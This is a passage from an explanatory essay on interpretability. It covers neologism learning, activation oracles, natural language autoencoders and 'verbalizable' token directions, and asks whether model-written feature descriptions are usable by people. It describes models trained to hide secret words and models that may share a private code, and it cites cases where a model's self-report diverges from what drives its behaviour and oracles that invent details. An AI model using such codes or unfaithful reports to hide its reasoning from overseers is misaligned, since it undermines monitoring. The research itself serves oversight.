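| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |

For five of the seven concepts, the description worked about as well as the new word or better. But the test measures only one effect of a description. The description for wrong answers included an instruction for Gemma to reply with a random word or a random string of characters. Such replies are certainly wrong, so the description could score 127% even if the wrong answers in the examples were quite different.

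The strangest synonym was "lack", which Gemma gave for the single-sentence word in an informal experiment. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's responses fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65% of the gap. Its recipe for tiramisu included the line "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect a model's behaviour as the new word does, but people see no connection in meaning.

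Some of the other odd synonyms have a simpler explanation. The word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Gemma was apparently describing the word that training started from, rather than what training added. This does not explain "lack", which is not a synonym of either starting word.

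Even so, "machine-only" is too strong. Few people would guess what a lack answer is, but anyone who had seen three of them could probably recognize a fourth. The label alone would mislead a reader, and people see most labels without examples.

Another new word is better evidence that a model can use a distinction people cannot apply. The word stood for responses to which Gemini gives a higher probability than to a reference response. People can define this concept but presumably could not sort responses by it just from reading them. Gemma produced such a response 67% of the time when the request used the new word, compared with 28% when its prompt contained five examples instead.

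### Asking questions about activations

Neologism learning starts from concepts that researchers have chosen. Activation oracles, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, developed from earlier work, start from a model's activations, as SAEs do. An oracle is a copy of the model under study, with extra training to answer English questions about activations. Its prompt contains a question and a placeholder token. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

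h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The oracle then processes the result like any other part of its prompt. It learned from about a million training examples to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, and predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations it received.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that had learned secrets in training. One set of 20 models hinted at a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, where the secret was the user's gender, the oracle beat the best earlier interpretability method, which used SAEs.

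The study did not score oracles and ordinary labels on the same features, so the gender test is its closest comparison of the two. Training oracles to interpret SAE features gave mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues, who trained models to explain their own SAE features and other internal computations, and found that a model explains its own computations better than a different model does. If so, a model has some access to its features that an outside explainer lacks, but like the outside explainer, it still has to describe them in English.

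An oracle can answer correctly without detecting the representation researchers are looking for, a problem known as text inversion. Suppose an activation comes from a story about a funeral, and the oracle is asked whether the model represents sadness. The oracle might recover the word "coffin" from the activation and infer that the story is sad, as any reader would. The secret-word test guards against this because the word does not appear in the text. A test with invented people does too, because the text gives only a person's name, and the model learned the person's favourite food and other facts in training. On that test, oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35%.

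Oracles also make things up. They aren't trained to express uncertainty, so they often guess. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that their answers were often too vague to be proved false, and that they confidently invented details when pressed for specifics. The two faults are connected because a vague answer has fewer details to get wrong. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) at first recorded more hallucinations when they trained an oracle to be more specific (*Building Better Activation Oracles*).

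Bauer and colleagues made new training questions from a model's written reasoning, which another model split in two. The oracle received activations from the first part and a question about the second. The questions were chosen to be hard to answer from the text of the first part alone. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on a new set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Bauer and colleagues still call the gain in capability marginal and say that the oracles often hallucinate.

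Repeating a question helps to identify some of the guesses. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight replies agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. The researchers could check the answers because they knew the secret words. Agreement might be a less reliable sign of accuracy for an unlabelled feature, because ten replies from one oracle can share a bias.

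An oracle can also distinguish cases that its answers don't separate. On a task about detecting flattery of the user, an oracle answered yes-or-no questions correctly only half the time, because it tended to say "No" to everything. But when researchers compared a case where "Yes" was correct with one where "No" was correct, the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability in the first case 83% of the time. They had to measure the oracle's activity to find out what it could distinguish, although they had built it to avoid the need for such measurements.

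### Rebuilding an activation from a description

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, so researchers must already know something about what the activations contain. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids this requirement by using two models. The verbalizer turns an activation h into text, and the reconstructor computes an activation ĥ from that text alone. Training reduces the average squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The system resembles an SAE with a few paragraphs of English in place of the list of feature activities, so it needs no separate labeling step. The trained versions recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

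Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* uses reconstruction accuracy to evaluate explanations because researchers do not know what an activation encodes and so cannot check an explanation directly. But good reconstruction does not require text that people can understand. If the verbalizer wrote "cheese" whenever the user seemed to be Russian, and the reconstructor learned the same code, the reconstruction error could be very small.

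Two restrictions keep the descriptions close to ordinary English. Both models first train on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and a penalty then discourages the verbalizer from changing how it writes. The models have a strict standard of success because they cannot change the activation to suit the description, but that standard does not determine what the words mean. The words get their usual meanings from human text, through the summaries.

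There is good evidence that people can use the descriptions, so they are not just a private code between two machines. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

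Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested a description by editing it. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added enough of the difference between the two results to Claude's activation, the second line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines. Because the researchers changed every word connected with the rabbit, the result is better evidence for the description's general theme than for any one claim in it.

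Individual claims in the descriptions are often false. A description may name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The training objective may encourage such errors, because naming a king efficiently conveys the dynasty to the reconstructor. A person reading the same sentence would think the text mentioned the king. The researchers therefore look for themes, and for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which are more likely to be true. Readers have to learn these habits before the descriptions are of much use, even though they are in English.

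### What a model is ready to say

If a model could put everything it represents into words, researchers might simply train it to do so. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to identify the part of a model's activity that it is ready to report. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in an activation h would change the model's final activations, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this over many tokens in 1,000 prompts:

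J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying J by the matrix that converts final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. A direction that raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one context and lowers it by 3 in another has an average effect of zero across the two, so it does not represent a general readiness to output the word.

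About 25 of these token directions are active at once in the middle layers, and together they account for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations. In one experiment, the researchers split Claude Sonnet 4.5's representation of each of various concepts into a part made of token directions, which had only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping one concept for another in the token-direction part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with only 5% for a change of the same size in the remainder.

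This result follows partly from the method, which selects directions for their effect on words. More surprisingly, the directions also affect reasoning that the model doesn't write out. Claude answers "8" when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered "6", although neither animal's name appeared in the prompt or the answer. Most of the experiments used Claude models, but *J-Space*, a commentary by an outside author, reproduces a small example on an open model.

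Variance measures the size of activity, not the number of facts, so it does not follow that 90% of what a model represents cannot be put into words. In a recording of a phone call from a train, the engine might supply 90% of the sound energy and the conversation 10%. The method also has directions only for single tokens, so it would miss a representation of "prompt injection" that differed from those of "prompt" and "injection".

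A model can also use information before it is ready to report it, then report it when asked. In one experiment, Claude continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right places, although no numbers appeared among the words it was ready to say. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared among those words at twenty places in the passage, and Claude answered "46". Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed the answer to "65" but did not change where Claude broke the lines. This fits the weak reading of Polanyi's slogan, on which people may be able to tell later what they cannot tell now.

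Researchers can also label activity that the model is not ready to report. Only a small fraction of SAE features line up with the token directions, and the others mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping. For example, "verbs ending in '-ing'" is a good English label even when the model is not about to mention verbs.

Some of what a model represents may still be impossible to put into words. The experiments used information that already has a name, such as a number or a language, so they do not show that a model could report everything else if asked. Gurnee and colleagues also found some word lists they could not interpret, and do not know whether these reflect noise, concepts without a one-token name, or content they failed to recognize.

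A model's report can also fail to reflect what guides its behaviour. When researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French", it identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A researcher who relied on its report would not have learned which language the model was using to continue the text.

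### Another string to read

A model's explanation of a feature is more text, which a person or another model must be able to use. A second model could explain that text, but its explanation would need interpreting too. Adding more models does not end this regress, which Wittgenstein described for rules.

A description that no person understands can still be useful to a language model. Suppose a model writes a 300-word description of a feature, and no person can work out from it where the feature will be active. A second model uses the description to predict which of 1,000 new passages activate the feature. Half of them do, and the model classifies 950 passages correctly, compared with 500 without the description. A researcher can check the predictions against the feature's recorded activity without understanding the description. The second model could also use the description to predict how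 switching the feature off will change the output, and the researcher could test that prediction by switching it off.

Such a test shows that the description works for the second model. This may be enough to automate a search for harmful features, but not to justify a decision to a regulator. The test also would not show that the second model used the words in their ordinary sense. Two models that trained together might share a code, and even separate models can share an association that people do not have, as Gemma and Gemini did with the word "lack".

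Paraphrasing could help to tell these cases apart. If a third party rewrote the 300 words but kept their ordinary meaning, the second model should sort the passages about as well as before if it relied on that meaning, and worse if it relied on a code. Researchers could try this on a small scale with the tiramisu recipe. If "a shortage answer" and "an answer with something missing" also shortened the recipe, the models would probably be stretching the ordinary meaning of "lack", as people do with slang. If only "lack" worked, the word would be closer to a code.
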